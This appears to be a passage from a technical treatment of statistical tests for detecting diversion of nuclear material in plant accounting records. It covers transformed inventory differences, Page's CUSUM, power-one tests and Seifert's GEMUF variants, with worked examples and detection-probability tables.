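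Sandia National Laboratories, in the documentation for its accountancy software, credits the idea to Pike and Woods, whose work came about two decades after Stewart's paper. Their name for the result, "independently transformed MUF" or ITMUF, is still used, but not always with the same meaning. In *Statistical analysis and Kalman filtering applied to nuclear materials accountancy*, Annibal (1990) uses "ITMUF" for a simpler version that assumes a fixed correlation between neighboring balances and none between others, and "MUFR" for the version that removes all the correlation in the series. The simpler version suits a plant that measures everything independently in each period and has a steady ratio of inventory to throughput. It can't remove the correlation that a shared calibration error creates between distant periods.

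The Kalman filter, a standard method in control engineering, gives the same results as Stewart's method. It tracks a changing quantity by repeatedly predicting its next value, comparing the prediction with a measurement, and averaging the two, weighted by their precision. In a plant, the prediction is the book inventory (the previous inventory estimate plus net transfers), and the average is Stewart's starting inventory. The difference between prediction and measurement is the transformed difference. Morrison and Pike (1977), in *Optimal State Estimation Theory Applied to Safeguards Accounting*, recommended the filter for estimating losses. (This was D. H. Pike, not the Pike at Reading.) They found that the filter is the best estimator, though cumulative sums also improve on single balances when inventory errors are large compared with transfer errors.

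Annibal concludes that all these methods give the same results when nothing is missing, provided they start from the same description of the measurement errors. They can differ once there is a loss. One version of the filter estimates the loss per period as a second unknown alongside the inventory, which makes it the best method if the loss is constant. Persistent errors complicate the filter because it has to track them as further unknowns. In *A Statistic Sensitive to Deviations from the Zero-Loss Condition in a Sequence*, Sellinschegg (1982) obtains the transformed series exactly from a linear transformation but only approximately from a Kalman filter.

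Today an inspector can let a standard matrix routine do the work. The Cholesky decomposition splits the covariance matrix Σ into a lower triangular matrix C, with zeros above its diagonal, and the transpose of C:

Σ = CC′

Multiplying the column of inventory differences by C⁻¹ removes the correlation and divides each transformed value by its standard deviation. According to Sandia's documentation, the transformation was quite difficult until the statistician Picard pointed out this shortcut. For the first two periods of the model plant, with systematic errors, the diagonal of C contains 4.00 and 3.97, and the entry below the diagonal is 0.53. If the first two inventory differences are 2.7 kg and 5.0 kg, the results are 2.7/4.00 = 0.67 and (5.0 − 0.13 × 2.7)/3.97 = 1.17, where 0.13 is 0.53/4.00.

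Because C is triangular, each result depends only on the current and earlier balances, so a new balance doesn't change the values already calculated unless the inspector revises the covariance matrix. To imitate a working plant, Sandia's software enlarges the matrix after each balance and recalculates all its entries, which makes this one of the program's slower calculations.

### Standardized differences and their thresholds

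The standardized series is called SITMUF. If the covariance matrix is correct and no material is missing, the SITMUF values are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. This holds for a plutonium plant with large calibration errors as well as a uranium store with small ones, so the thresholds for a given false alarm probability depend only on the type of test and the length of the series.

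The simplest test raises an alarm when any single value is too far from zero in either direction. Because the values are independent, the probability of no false alarm in n periods is the product of the probabilities for each period. For an overall false alarm probability of 5%, each period must therefore pass with probability 0.95^(1/n). The threshold is 1.96 standard deviations for one period, 2.24 for two, and 3.33 for sixty. To set the threshold with the original differences, the inspector would have to simulate the particular plant or evaluate a normal distribution in as many dimensions as there are periods. For Page's test and other cumulative sum tests on the transformed values, an inspector can find thresholds by simulation once and reuse them at any plant.

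Sandia's documentation adds that the variance of the transformed series falls over time as the estimated covariance matrix approaches the true one, which raises the detection probability. A better estimate may well help, but in the model plant the standard deviation before standardization falls from 4.0 kg to 2.5 kg even when the covariance matrix is exactly right from the first week. Most of the gain can therefore come from having a longer record to predict from.

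### Why a loss can look like a gain

Diversion can only raise the expected inventory difference, so a test for high values alone works for the original series. The transformed series, however, can have a negative expected value even during diversion. In the second period of the model plant, this happens if the diverter takes less than 13% of the amount taken in the first.

The effect is much larger after a long loss. Suppose a diverter takes 1 kg in each of the first 40 weeks and then stops. By then the transformation subtracts about 1 kg a week as the normal shortfall. In the first week without a loss, the ordinary difference has an expected value of zero and the transformed one about −1 kg. The correction carries over into the following balances, and by the ninth week without a loss the expected value is about −3 kg, more than one standard deviation below zero. This drop is the clearest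 sign of diversion in the record, and an inspector who watched only for high values would miss it.

In the opposite case, a loss of 1 kg per period begins after 40 periods without losses. The loss first appears as +1 kg in the transformed series and grows to about +3 kg by its ninth week. Sellinschegg's simulations are consistent with this. A test on the cumulative sum of the standardized values detected both abrupt and protracted losses with fairly high probability when they followed a loss-free period.

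Avenhaus and colleagues therefore use two-sided tests for long records, with alarms for values that are too high or too low. For two periods they consider a one-sided test sufficient. Over 60 periods, adding the second side raises the threshold for single values only modestly, from 3.14 to 3.33 standard deviations. Annibal also supports testing both sides, because an apparent gain outside the expected range needs investigating too. An inspector can't tell from a low value whether a loss has ended, an instrument has changed, or someone has made a recording error.

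### Estimating the size of a constant loss

After an alarm, the inspector will want to know how much is missing. Stewart's later article, *Minimum Variance Linear Unbiased Estimators of Loss and Inventory*, describes several ways to estimate the inventory and a constant loss per period together. Some use ordinary regression programs, and others update the estimate after each balance. One of the methods is simple enough for a desk calculator.

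The transformed series makes the calculation easy to follow. Let k(i) be the expected value of the i-th transformed difference for a loss of 1 kg per period, as in the table above, and let v(i) be its variance. Each transformed difference divided by k(i) is a separate estimate of the loss per period. Since these estimates are independent, the best combination weights each by its precision:

estimated loss per period = Σ k(i) MUFR(i)/v(i) ÷ Σ k(i)²/v(i)

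Here Σ means a sum over all periods. In terms of the original differences, the result is the same weighted sum Jaech proposed for a constant loss, because only one unbiased weighted sum has the least variance for a given covariance matrix. For three periods with random errors only, the weights are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30. The first and last balances get less weight because they include the inventory errors at the ends of the record, which do not cancel.

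When the only errors are random, Stewart's estimate of the loss per period has a standard deviation of 0.30 kg after ten periods, compared with 0.37 kg for the plain average of the ten differences. Adding the plant's systematic errors raises both to 2.6 kg. A calibration error that shifts every balance by the same amount also shifts any unbiased estimate of a constant loss by that amount, and a longer record doesn't reduce the shift.

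### What the transformation leaves open

Sandia National Laboratories' *Covariance Matrix* states that nobody can know the exact covariance matrix in practice, so all of these calculations depend on an estimate. The two weights for the second period, +0.48 and −0.13, show how much the estimate matters. Errors in the matrix are especially serious for slow losses.

The transformation also adds no information. An inspector can reverse it and recover the original differences, so the Neyman-Pearson test for a known loss pattern gives the same result on either series. The whole-period test still provides the best guarantee against an unknown pattern, and that guarantee is unchanged.

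The inspector still has to choose a rule for raising an alarm on the transformed values, and checking each value separately is a poor rule for slow losses. For two periods and a total loss of 19.9 kg, Avenhaus and colleagues calculate that separate checks detect the loss with a probability of 99.9% if it all occurs in the second period, but only 88% if it is split evenly between the two. The whole-period test reaches 95% in both cases. To detect a slow loss, the inspector has to let small deviations in the same direction add up from one period to the next. Avenhaus and colleagues also caution that the smaller variances of the transformed values don't prove that separate checks on them detect more than separate checks on the original differences. They could not settle this analytically, but in their numerical examples the transformed values did better for a wide range of cases.

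## Page's test and other cumulative sums

The running total accumulates evidence of a slow loss, but also months of old measurement error. The British statistician E. S. Page proposed a compromise in 1954 for quality control in factories. Inspectors there commonly used the chart that Walter Shewhart had introduced in the 1920s, which compares each new measurement with fixed limits. The chart works well when a machine breaks down. But when a setting shifts slightly and stays there, the chart ignores useful information in the recent measurements, as Bourazas points out in lecture slides on process control.

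Page's test is a cumulative sum test, or CUSUM. After each balance period, the inspector updates a single number:

S(i) = max(0, S(i−1) + x(i) − k)

The sum S starts at zero, and the inspector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The new observation, x(i), is usually the standardized transformed inventory difference.

The inspector subtracts the allowance k in every period, so without a loss the sum tends to fall by k per period until it reaches zero. A loss that raises the average of x above k makes the sum climb instead. The threshold h sets how far it has to climb, so a higher h means fewer false alarms but slower detection. *Page's trend test*, a page in the documentation for Sandia National Laboratories' accountancy software, recommends setting k to half the loss the inspector wants to detect, measured in standard deviations.

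With k = 0.5 and h = 3.5, an invented series of ten values gives:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |

The sum stays at zero for three periods, starts to climb in the fourth, and passes 3.5 in the tenth. No single value exceeds 1.645, the 5% threshold for one balance. An inspector who checked all ten values separately would need an even higher threshold, 2.57, to keep the overall false alarm probability at 5%.

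Sandia's documentation gives the same formula, but the code printed below it adds each new value to the previous standardized difference instead of the previous sum, so each result depends only on the current and previous periods. If the program runs as printed, its result for this series never rises above 1.9, and there is no alarm.

### Why the sum restarts at zero

Page originally defined the test differently, and Avenhaus and colleagues show that the two definitions are equivalent. In the original, the inspector keeps a plain running total of x − k and raises an alarm when it is more than h above its lowest point so far. The height above that low point is the largest sum of x − k over any stretch of periods ending with the current one. In effect, the inspector tries every possible starting date for the loss and keeps the one with the strongest evidence. The last zero also gives an estimate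 of when the loss began, which in the example is the fourth period.

The plain total of the ten values is 7.2. A whole-period test on these ten periods alone would also raise an alarm, since its 5% threshold is 1.645 × √10, or 5.2. But suppose ten periods without a loss came first and their values added to −4, which is not unusual. The total over all twenty periods is then 3.2, below the threshold of 7.4. Page's sum can't be below zero when the loss begins, so it still raises the alarm in the same period or earlier.

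The advantage is smaller when the loss lasts about as long as the period that the plain total covers. *Development of Pattern Recognition Options for Combining Safeguards Subsystems* (Burr, Hamada and Skurikhin, 2012) considers a loss over twelve consecutive periods that a yearly total would detect with 95% probability if the loss fell within one accounting year. If the loss can start at any time, and so can straddle two years, the probability drops to 75%. Page's test reaches 79% in this example, though the figure depends on the covariance matrix. A scan test, which looks for the largest total in a moving window, reaches 94%. The scan test works best when its window is as long as the loss, but an inspector rarely knows that length. Burr and colleagues say Page's test is often the second-best choice for a wide variety of loss patterns.

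### A chain of Wald's tests

The rule that k should be half the loss comes from the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War to choose between two fully specified hypotheses without fixing the number of observations in advance. After each observation, the inspector updates the likelihood ratio and stops when it is high enough to conclude that the loss occurred or low enough to rule it out.

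Suppose x has standard deviation one, and its mean is zero without a loss and μ with one. Each observation then adds

μx − μ²/2 = μ(x − μ/2)

to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Dividing by μ leaves x − μ/2, which is the step in Page's test with k = μ/2. The allowance lies halfway between the two means because that is where an observation favors neither hypothesis. For a loss of one standard deviation, a value of 0.4 is slightly more probable without the loss, so it lowers the sum, and a value of 0.6 raises it.

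Wald's test alone is awkward for safeguards because it can end with the conclusion that nothing is missing, and a diverter could start the next day. Page's test runs a series of Wald's tests, each starting at zero. Whenever one ends at the lower boundary, which is also zero, the inspector starts another. The series stops only when one reaches the upper boundary, h. *Timely Detection of Materials Loss* (Markin and Shipley, 1982) compared Wald's test, Page's test and a modified version of Page's test for nuclear plants, using the expected time to detect a loss and the probability of detecting an abrupt loss.

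### How long the test takes to signal

Page's test has no natural end, so statisticians usually describe it by its average run length, the average number of periods until an alarm. This should be long when there is no loss and short when there is one. For a test that checks each independent value separately, the average run length is one divided by the probability of an alarm in a single period, so a false alarm probability of 5% per period gives an average of 20 periods between false alarms.

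For Page's test, the chain provides a similar formula. Avenhaus and colleagues divide the expected length of one of Wald's tests by the probability that it ends at h:

average run length = N / (1 − P)

N is the expected number of periods in a single test that starts at zero, and P is the probability that it ends back at zero. With k = 0.5, h = 3.5 and no loss, tests last about 1.9 periods on average, and just under 1% of them reach h, so a false alarm occurs about every 200 periods. If the mean rises by one standard deviation, the average run length drops to about seven periods.

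To calculate these numbers exactly, the inspector can consider what happens in the next period. If the sum is now at z, the new observation either sends it to zero, moves it to some value y below h, or ends the test. Writing L(z) for the expected number of periods still to come gives

L(z) = 1 + L(0) F(k − z) + ∫ L(y) f(y − z + k) dy

where the integral runs from 0 to h, f is the probability density of an observation and F its cumulative distribution. A computer can solve this by dividing the range from 0 to h into small steps.

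The next table compares a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 with a single-value threshold of three standard deviations, the usual limit on a Shewhart chart. Both tests are two-sided. The figures for shifts of up to one standard deviation come from the statistics program JMP, and the last two rows extend the calculation with the same settings.

| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Average run length, single-value threshold | Average run length, CUSUM |
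|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM raises fewer false alarms than the single-value threshold and detects a shift of half a standard deviation four times as fast. This speed advantage shrinks as the shift grows, and the single-value threshold is faster for a shift of three standard deviations.

The setting k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation, but the model reprocessing plant may lose much less than that. A loss of 1 kg per balance period is a quarter of a standard deviation of the ordinary inventory difference, so the rule gives k = 0.125. To keep false alarms at one in 465 periods, the inspector then has to raise h to about 12.9. If the values were independent, these settings would shorten the average run length for the small shift from 139 periods to about 81, but lengthen it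 from 10 to about 15 for a shift of one standard deviation and from under 3 to about 5 for a shift of three.

Average run length can also be converted roughly into a false alarm probability for a record of fixed length. A test that raises a false alarm every 200 periods on average has about an 18% chance of raising one in a working year of 40 periods, which is more than most inspectors would accept. Burr and colleagues treat a false alarm probability of 5% per year and an average run length of 20 years as alternative ways to set the thresholds. With 40 periods a year and k = 0.5, either requires an h of about 4.8.

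### In what sense Page's test is optimal

In 1971 Gary Lorden asked which test detects a change fastest, on average, among all tests with the same average run length before a false alarm. He assumed the worst about when the change occurs and what the earlier data look like. For Page's test, the worst case is a change that begins while the sum is at zero. Lorden proved that no test can do appreciably better than Page's when false alarms are very rare. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that Page's test is exactly optimal for any false alarm rate. Avenhaus and colleagues wrote in 1985 that there was no such result for speed, although Lorden had already proved his theorem.

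Both proofs assume that the observations are independent, that their distribution is known before and after the change, and that the change lasts until the alarm. Inventory differences meet these conditions only in part. The inspector must first remove their correlation, which requires the right covariance matrix. The diverter chooses the size of the loss, so the inspector does not know the distribution after the change. A diverter who knows k can take so little that the mean stays below it, and the sum then reaches h only because of measurement error. Taking everything in one week produces a single high value, for which a single-value threshold is the better test.

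### Raw and transformed differences

Inspectors can apply Page's test to the original inventory differences or to the transformed ones, but the original series is easier to analyze. If the transfer errors are independent from one period to the next, a constant loss shifts every difference by the same amount, and Avenhaus and colleagues derive an equation for the average run length with and without the loss. The correlation between consecutive balances complicates the equation only slightly, because one can track the sum and the latest inventory error together.

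A simple substitution extends the run-length equation to persistent calibration errors. An error that adds an amount e to every balance has the same effect on the sum as reducing k by e, so the inspector calculates the run length for each possible e and averages the results. That average covers plants that behave very differently. If the instruments overstate the inventory difference, the sum climbs and soon raises a false alarm, whereas errors in the other direction can keep it near zero for years, even during a loss.

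For the original differences, Avenhaus and colleagues set k to zero in their numerical comparison and chose h to fit the assumed errors. With k at zero, the sum has no downward drift, and the test behaves much like the plain running total. It works well for a constant loss over the whole record but poorly for a loss that begins later.

The transformed series has the opposite strengths. In the model plant, a loss of 1 kg per period that begins in the first period never shifts the standardized values by more than 0.25. An allowance of 0.5 exceeds this shift, so the loss alone never raises the sum above zero. If the same loss begins after 40 periods without loss, the expected values grow from 0.4 to about 1.2. With no measurement error in those weeks, the sum would pass 4.8 in the tenth week of the loss, when 10 kg of plutonium would be gone. The optimality theorems don't cover this case because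 the shift changes from week to week, and Avenhaus and colleagues had to simulate the test's performance.

They nevertheless consider the transformed differences much more efficient. One reservation is that errors in the covariance matrix change the transformed values themselves, whereas an inspector using the original differences needs the matrix only to set the thresholds. Avenhaus and colleagues left open how much such errors matter. Almost three decades later, *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* (Burr and Hamada, 2013) included the effect of an estimated matrix in a comparison of yearly and continuous testing.

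Since a loss can push the transformed differences below zero, particularly after it stops, Page's test on them usually has two sides. The inspector keeps a separate sum for low values, which the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* writes as

S⁻(i) = max(0, S⁻(i−1) − x(i) − k)

and raises an alarm when either sum exceeds h. False alarms become twice as frequent for the same h. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, one side alone has an average run length of about 930 periods, and both together have the 465 in the table.

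### Two tests for two kinds of loss

No single pair of k and h detects both sudden and slow losses well, so Barry J. Jones of British Nuclear Fuels proposed in 1986 that inspectors run two Page's tests on the same transformed series. He described an improved version in the *News about ESARDA* (1989) of the ESARDA Bulletin, published by the European safeguards research association. His example, with 40 balances over a 240-day campaign, resembles the reprocessing plant that his company was then preparing to open at Sellafield.

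For abrupt losses, Jones sets h to zero and k to 3.48. With h at zero, the test is a single-value threshold: any value above 3.48 standard deviations raises an alarm at once. For protracted losses, he sets h to 7.8 and k to 0.244. In the invented series above, this second sum would have reached only 5.7 by the tenth period and would raise an alarm after about three more periods like the last seven.

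Jones limits the false alarm probability per campaign to 1% for the abrupt test and 4% for the protracted one. By Bonferroni's inequality, the probability that at least one of them gives a false alarm is then at most 5%, however strongly the two tests are correlated. Avenhaus and colleagues had suggested the same safeguard for a different pair of tests, one on the cumulative sum of the original differences and one on the transformed differences. They warned against running every available test at once, because there would be too many false alarms.

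Jones's settings depend on what he wanted to minimize. In his original version, he had chosen an h of 13.5 and a k close to zero for the protracted test, which gave the highest probability of eventually detecting a loss spread over the entire campaign. But an eventual alarm may come after most of the material has gone. He therefore switched to the average loss per campaign, assuming that the diversion stops at the alarm:

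average loss = Σ L(i) × (p(i) − p(i−1)) + L(n) × (1 − p(n))

Here L(i) is the amount taken by the end of period i, p(i) is the probability of an alarm by then, and n is the last period. With the original settings and a planned diversion of 20.8 kg, a diversion concentrated in the first ten periods was the most likely to be detected eventually, with a probability of 99.8%, but it also had the highest average loss, 14.8 kg. The high threshold delayed the alarm while the diverter took 2 kg per period.

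Lowering h to 7.8, and raising k to keep the false alarm probability at 4%, reduced that average loss to 11.7 kg. For a loss spread over the whole campaign, the average fell from 13.6 to 12.6 kg, but the probability of eventual detection also fell, from 92% to 86%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much an authority values an early alarm. Taking balances more often also reduced the average loss. With a single balance at the end, the diverter would always remove the full 20.8 kg. Eight balances reduced the average loss to 13.1 kg, and 40 reduced it by only another 0.5 kg.

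These results come from a favorable model. The throughput error for the campaign is √40 times the error for one period, which implies that Jones assumed errors that were independent from period to period and left out the calibration errors that can hide a loss present from the start.

His scheme also leaves a gap at the end of each campaign if the sums restart at zero. To close it, *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015) proposes combining fixed and continuous decisions. The authority still reaches a verdict every year, when many plants partly shut down for cleaning and the material is easier to measure. But the sequential test continues from one year into the next, so a diverter can't weaken the evidence by splitting a loss between two accounting years.

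### The power-one test

Page's test is certain to raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. Around 1970 Herbert Robbins and his colleagues developed a test that keeps the total false alarm probability below a chosen limit α, even if the record never ends. The test still eventually detects any constant shift in the mean with probability one, so it is called a power-one test.

The test uses the plain running total of the standardized values, without an allowance and without restarts. After period i, the inspector compares its absolute value with the boundary

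b(i) = √((i + m) × (ln(i/m + 1) − 2 ln α))

The boundary comes from averaging the likelihood ratio over all possible sizes of shift, with more weight on small ones. When there is no shift, the probability that this average ever exceeds 1/α is at most α, no matter how many times the inspector looks. The number m sets how the permitted false alarms are spread over time.

Without a loss, the running total typically strays from zero by about the square root of the number of periods. The boundary widens slightly faster, so the total becomes less and less likely to cross it. A constant loss in independent data makes the total grow in proportion to the number of periods, so it eventually crosses the boundary. With α at 5% and m at 10, the boundary is 11.6 after 10 periods, 19.5 after 40 and 23.6 after 60. A two-sided whole-period test has a lower threshold after 60 periods, 15.2, because it is applied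 only once, whereas the running total can be checked every week indefinitely.

A wide boundary delays detection when a loss starts late. Suppose the mean rises by one standard deviation after 40 periods in which the values added up to zero. The running total then takes about 25 more periods to cross the boundary, while the CUSUM in the table takes about 10 on average. The CUSUM is faster because its threshold doesn't widen as the record grows, but for the same reason it keeps producing false alarms for as long as the test runs.

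Sellinschegg applied a modified power-one test to the running total of standardized transformed differences. A power-one test is certain to detect a loss eventually, but not in a record with a fixed end, so inspectors have to find its detection probability by simulation. That certainty also depends on a constant shift in the transformed values, which a constant loss doesn't produce when calibration errors persist. *Statistical Near-Real-Time Accountancy Procedures Applied to AGNS Minirun Data Using PROSA* (Beedgen, 1988) describes a computer program that runs both a power-one test and a CUSUM on the transformed differences, and two other tests on the original series.

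## GEMUF: estimating the loss pattern from the data

One of the other two tests in Beedgen's program is GEMUF, short for "geschätzter MUF-Test" ("estimated MUF test"). Rolf Seifert of the Karlsruhe nuclear research center presented it at an IAEA symposium in Vienna in 1986. The best test for a known loss pattern m uses the statistic m′Σ⁻¹x, but only the diverter knows m. In GEMUF, the inspector estimates m from the inventory differences and uses that estimate in the statistic.

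### Why Karlsruhe wanted another test

The first version of the program, PROSA, ran three tests: the running total, Page's test and the power-one test. Beedgen (1987), in *Present and Future Aspects of PROSA*, explains that the power-one test added little because its statistic is so similar to Page's. Page's test and the running total were also both poor at detecting some losses. In a model reprocessing plant that handles 500 tonnes of fuel a year, for example, the running total has only about an 11% chance of detecting a loss of 30 kg of plutonium in the last of 23 balance periods. When Beedgen simulated one record with such a loss, the running total stayed below its threshold, but GEMUF raised an alarm in the last period. He proposed replacing the power-one test with GEMUF.

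### Putting an estimate into the best test

If M̂ is the estimated loss pattern, the GEMUF statistic is

M̂′Σ⁻¹x

After each balance, the inspector re-estimates the whole loss pattern from the data so far, recalculates the statistic and compares it with that period's threshold. The inspector finds the thresholds by simulation, as with the CUMUF test.

Seifert (1987), in *Der GEMUF-Test und Fragen zur Near-Real-Time-Accountancy*, points out that the whole-period test is the special case in which the "estimated" pattern is always the one hardest to detect, whatever the data. That estimate has no random error, but it is right only if the diverter follows that pattern.

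The version called V1 goes to the other extreme and takes each period's inventory difference as the estimate of that period's loss. This estimate is unbiased, because the expected value of an inventory difference is the amount lost. The statistic becomes

x′Σ⁻¹x

Suppose the first two inventory differences at the model plant that closes its balance every five days are 2.7 kg and 5.0 kg. Multiplying them by the inverse covariance matrix gives 0.129 and 0.295, so the V1 statistic is 2.7 × 0.129 + 5.0 × 0.295 = 1.82.

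### V1 as a sum of squares

V1 has a simple relation to the standardized transformed differences, z = C⁻¹x. Because Σ = CC′, the V1 statistic is

x′Σ⁻¹x = z′z = z(1)² + z(2)² + … + z(n)²

In the example, the standardized values are 0.67 and 1.17, and their squares again add up to 1.82.

If nothing is missing and the covariance matrix is correct, the z values are independent and standard normal. The sum of their squares over n periods then follows a chi-square distribution with n degrees of freedom, which has a mean of n and a variance of 2n. For a single check at a fixed end date, the inspector can look up the threshold in a table. With a false alarm probability of 5%, the threshold is 5.99 for two periods and 79.1 for sixty.

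An inspector who tests after every balance still has to simulate the thresholds, because the successive sums overlap. The same thresholds then work at every plant, as with other tests on the standardized transformed differences.

### Losses, gains and wrong error estimates

Because of the squaring, the V1 statistic stays the same if every inventory difference in a record changes sign, so a gain of 8 kg is as likely to trigger an alarm as a loss of 8 kg in the same period. The other versions of GEMUF, which average neighboring periods, have the same property because reversing the signs of the data also reverses the estimated pattern, and the two changes cancel in the product. After an alarm, the inspector has to look at the differences themselves, or their running total, to see whether material seems to be missing.

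A wrong covariance matrix can also trigger an alarm. Seifert (1996), in *Statistische Materialbilanzierungsverfahren zur on-line Meßinstrumentüberwachung*, uses GEMUF to look for faulty instruments. He simulates a process unit that holds 500 g of material and receives and ships 100 g per period. The inspector assumes a random error of 1% in every measurement, but the inventory measurement has an error of 2%. Although nothing is missing, GEMUF raises an alarm with almost 50% probability within three periods and with 90% probability within ten. The sum of squares in V1 explains these alarms, since its expected value after ten periods is about 37, compared with 10 if the assumed errors were correct. This sensitivity is useful for monitoring instruments, but in safeguards, underestimating the measurement error may lead to a theft investigation when nothing is missing.

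### How V1 loses power over many periods

The cost of leaving the pattern open is easiest to see with the loss pattern that is hardest to detect. Let

λ = m′Σ⁻¹m

The whole-period test is the best test for this pattern, and it detects the loss with probability Φ(√λ − 1.645). For a detection probability of 94%, √λ − 1.645 must be 1.555, so √λ is 3.20 and λ is 10.2. In the model plant, this corresponds to a total loss of about 490 kg over 60 periods without recalibration.

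The power of V1 also follows from λ. A loss shifts the mean of each standardized value z(i) by some amount μ(i), which raises the expected value of its square from 1 to 1 + μ(i)². The squared shifts add up to λ. With 60 periods, the V1 statistic then has

mean = 60 + 10.2 = 70.2

variance = 2 × 60 + 4 × 10.2 = 161

and a standard deviation of 12.7. The threshold of 79.1 is 0.70 standard deviations above the mean. A normal approximation gives a 24% chance of exceeding it, and a correction for the skewness of the distribution lowers this to 23%. V1 therefore detects roughly a quarter of the losses that the whole-period test detects with 94% probability. To reach 94% with V1, the total loss would have to be about 2.1 times as large.

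One way to picture the difference is to treat the n standardized values as the coordinates of a point. Measurement error scatters the point around the origin, and a loss moves the center of the scatter by a distance √λ in a direction that depends on the loss pattern. The whole-period test measures movement in only one direction. V1 measures the distance from the origin in all n directions, so the random scatter in every one of them counts against the loss. For the same λ of 10.2, V1's detection probability falls as the number of periods grows:

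| Periods | 1 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 detection probability | 89% | 55% | 41% | 23% |

Even with one period V1 falls short of 94%, because half of its false alarm probability goes to gains.

V1's power at a fixed end date depends on the loss pattern only through λ. The worst pattern has the smallest λ for a given total, so the same pattern is hardest to detect with both tests. Any other pattern with the same total has a larger λ, so V1 does better, while the whole-period test stays at 94%.

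Checking V1 after every balance can also improve its power against a constant loss. When calibration errors persist, such a loss appears in the transformed differences mainly in the first few periods. In the 60-period example, λ reaches about 9.6 of its final 10.2 after five periods, when the statistic contains only five squares. Seifert's simulations include a similar case, a constant loss of 300 kg over 20 periods. With his covariance matrix, a single V1 check at the end would detect this loss with about 46% probability, compared with 68% for his sequential version.

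### Averaging neighboring periods

V1 estimates each period's loss from a single inventory difference, which makes the estimate very noisy. Seifert reduces the noise by averaging neighboring periods. V3B uses the period itself and one on each side. V4B uses the period, the two before it and the one after it, and V5B uses two on each side. V5B3 covers the same five periods as V5B but gives the middle one triple weight:

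M̂(i) = (x(i−2) + x(i−1) + 3x(i) + x(i+1) + x(i+2)) / 7

Suppose the inventory differences in periods 4 to 8 are 2, −1, 9, 3 and 0 kg. The V5B3 estimate of the loss in period 6 is (2 − 1 + 27 + 3 + 0)/7 = 4.4 kg. When the balance for period 6 closes, however, the inspector doesn't yet have the last two values, so Seifert's rule averages the available ones, which gives (2 − 1 + 27)/5 = 5.6 kg. The estimate falls to 31/6, or 5.2 kg, after period 7 and to 4.4 kg after period 8.

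Averaging lowers the variance but introduces bias. If 10 kg disappears in period 6 alone, the expected V5B estimate is 2 kg in each of periods 4 to 8. Seifert measures bias by summing the absolute differences between the expected estimate and the true loss over all periods. Here the differences are 8 kg in period 6 and 2 kg in each of the other four periods, a total of 16 kg. He describes the choice of estimate as a dilemma, because reducing the bias generally increases the variance.

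The next table shows both measures applied to his model plant, along with the estimates from the example. The standard deviations cover random error only. All five versions also share a calibration error with a standard deviation of 4.45 kg, which averaging can't reduce.

| Version | Estimate for period 6 in the example (kg) | Standard deviation from random error (kg) | Bias for an isolated loss of 10 kg (kg) |
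|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 9.0 | 3.2 | 0 |
| V3B | 3.7 | 1.2 | 13.3 |
| V4B | 3.3 | 1.0 | 15.0 |
| V5B | 2.6 | 0.8 | 16.0 |
| V5B3 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 11.4 |

Averaging only three periods removes most of the random error, because the inventory measurements between those periods cancel. V5B3 has slightly less random error than V3B and less bias for an isolated loss. If the same amount disappears in every period, all five versions are unbiased, and V5B has the smallest variance.

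### How the versions compare

Seifert tested the five versions on the Karlsruhe model plant with a throughput of 1,000 tonnes a year. He used 20 balance periods of 15 working days each, with no recalibration and an overall false alarm probability of 5%. He simulated 1,000 or 1,200 records for each loss pattern.

One entry in Seifert's measurement model appears to be wrong. He gives the shared calibration error a variance of 19.8 kg² per period, three times the value for a five-day period. But as he notes elsewhere in the report, the variance of systematic errors grows with the square of the time, so a period three times as long should have nine times the variance, or about 59.5 kg². His detection probabilities for losses that start in the first period are therefore probably too high. The mistake matters less for the ranking of the versions, because he tested them all with the same matrix.

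He used 14 loss patterns. Four have a constant loss over 13 or all 20 periods, three have losses in two separate blocks of four periods, and three have four isolated losses. In the other four, losses alternate with gains, but the total is still a loss. The table shows the probability of detection by the end of the record for six of these patterns, followed by his averages. The total loss is 40 kg except in the second row.

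| Loss pattern | V1 | V3B | V4B | V5B | V5B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, periods 1–13 | 74% | 83% | 90% | 90% | 88% |
| Constant, all 20 periods, 100 kg | 10% | 14% | 15% | 16% | 14% |
| Two blocks, periods 3–6 and 12–15 | 94% | 98% | 97% | 95% | 96% |
| Isolated, periods 4, 8, 12 and 16 | 93% | 66% | 35% | 23% | 71% |
| Loss and gain in alternate periods | 70% | 7% | 9% | 25% | 53% |
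| Loss and gain alternating, with a neutral period between them | 99% | 84% | 28% | 16% | 80% |
| Average of the ten patterns without gains | 78.7% | 79.5% | 75.4% | 71.9% | 80.9% |
| Average of all 14 patterns | 82.1% | 75.4% | 67.5% | 65.6% | 81.0% |

The first two rows show that detection depends heavily on whether the loss stops. All five versions detect 40 kg spread over the first 13 periods far more often than 100 kg spread over all 20. In the shorter case, the inventory differences drop when the loss ends, and Seifert's curves show V5B3's detection probability rising almost immediately afterwards.

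For long constant losses, the versions with the most averaging usually do best. V1 does best against isolated losses, where averaging can put the loss in the wrong period. With a loss of 10 kg every fourth period, each V4B average contains exactly one loss, so its expected estimate is 2.5 kg in almost every period. V5B does even worse, because its estimates are highest in periods when nothing is missing. Its five-period window contains one loss when centered on a loss, but two when centered midway between losses. Part of the poor result for these two versions therefore comes from Seifert's choice of a four-period spacing.

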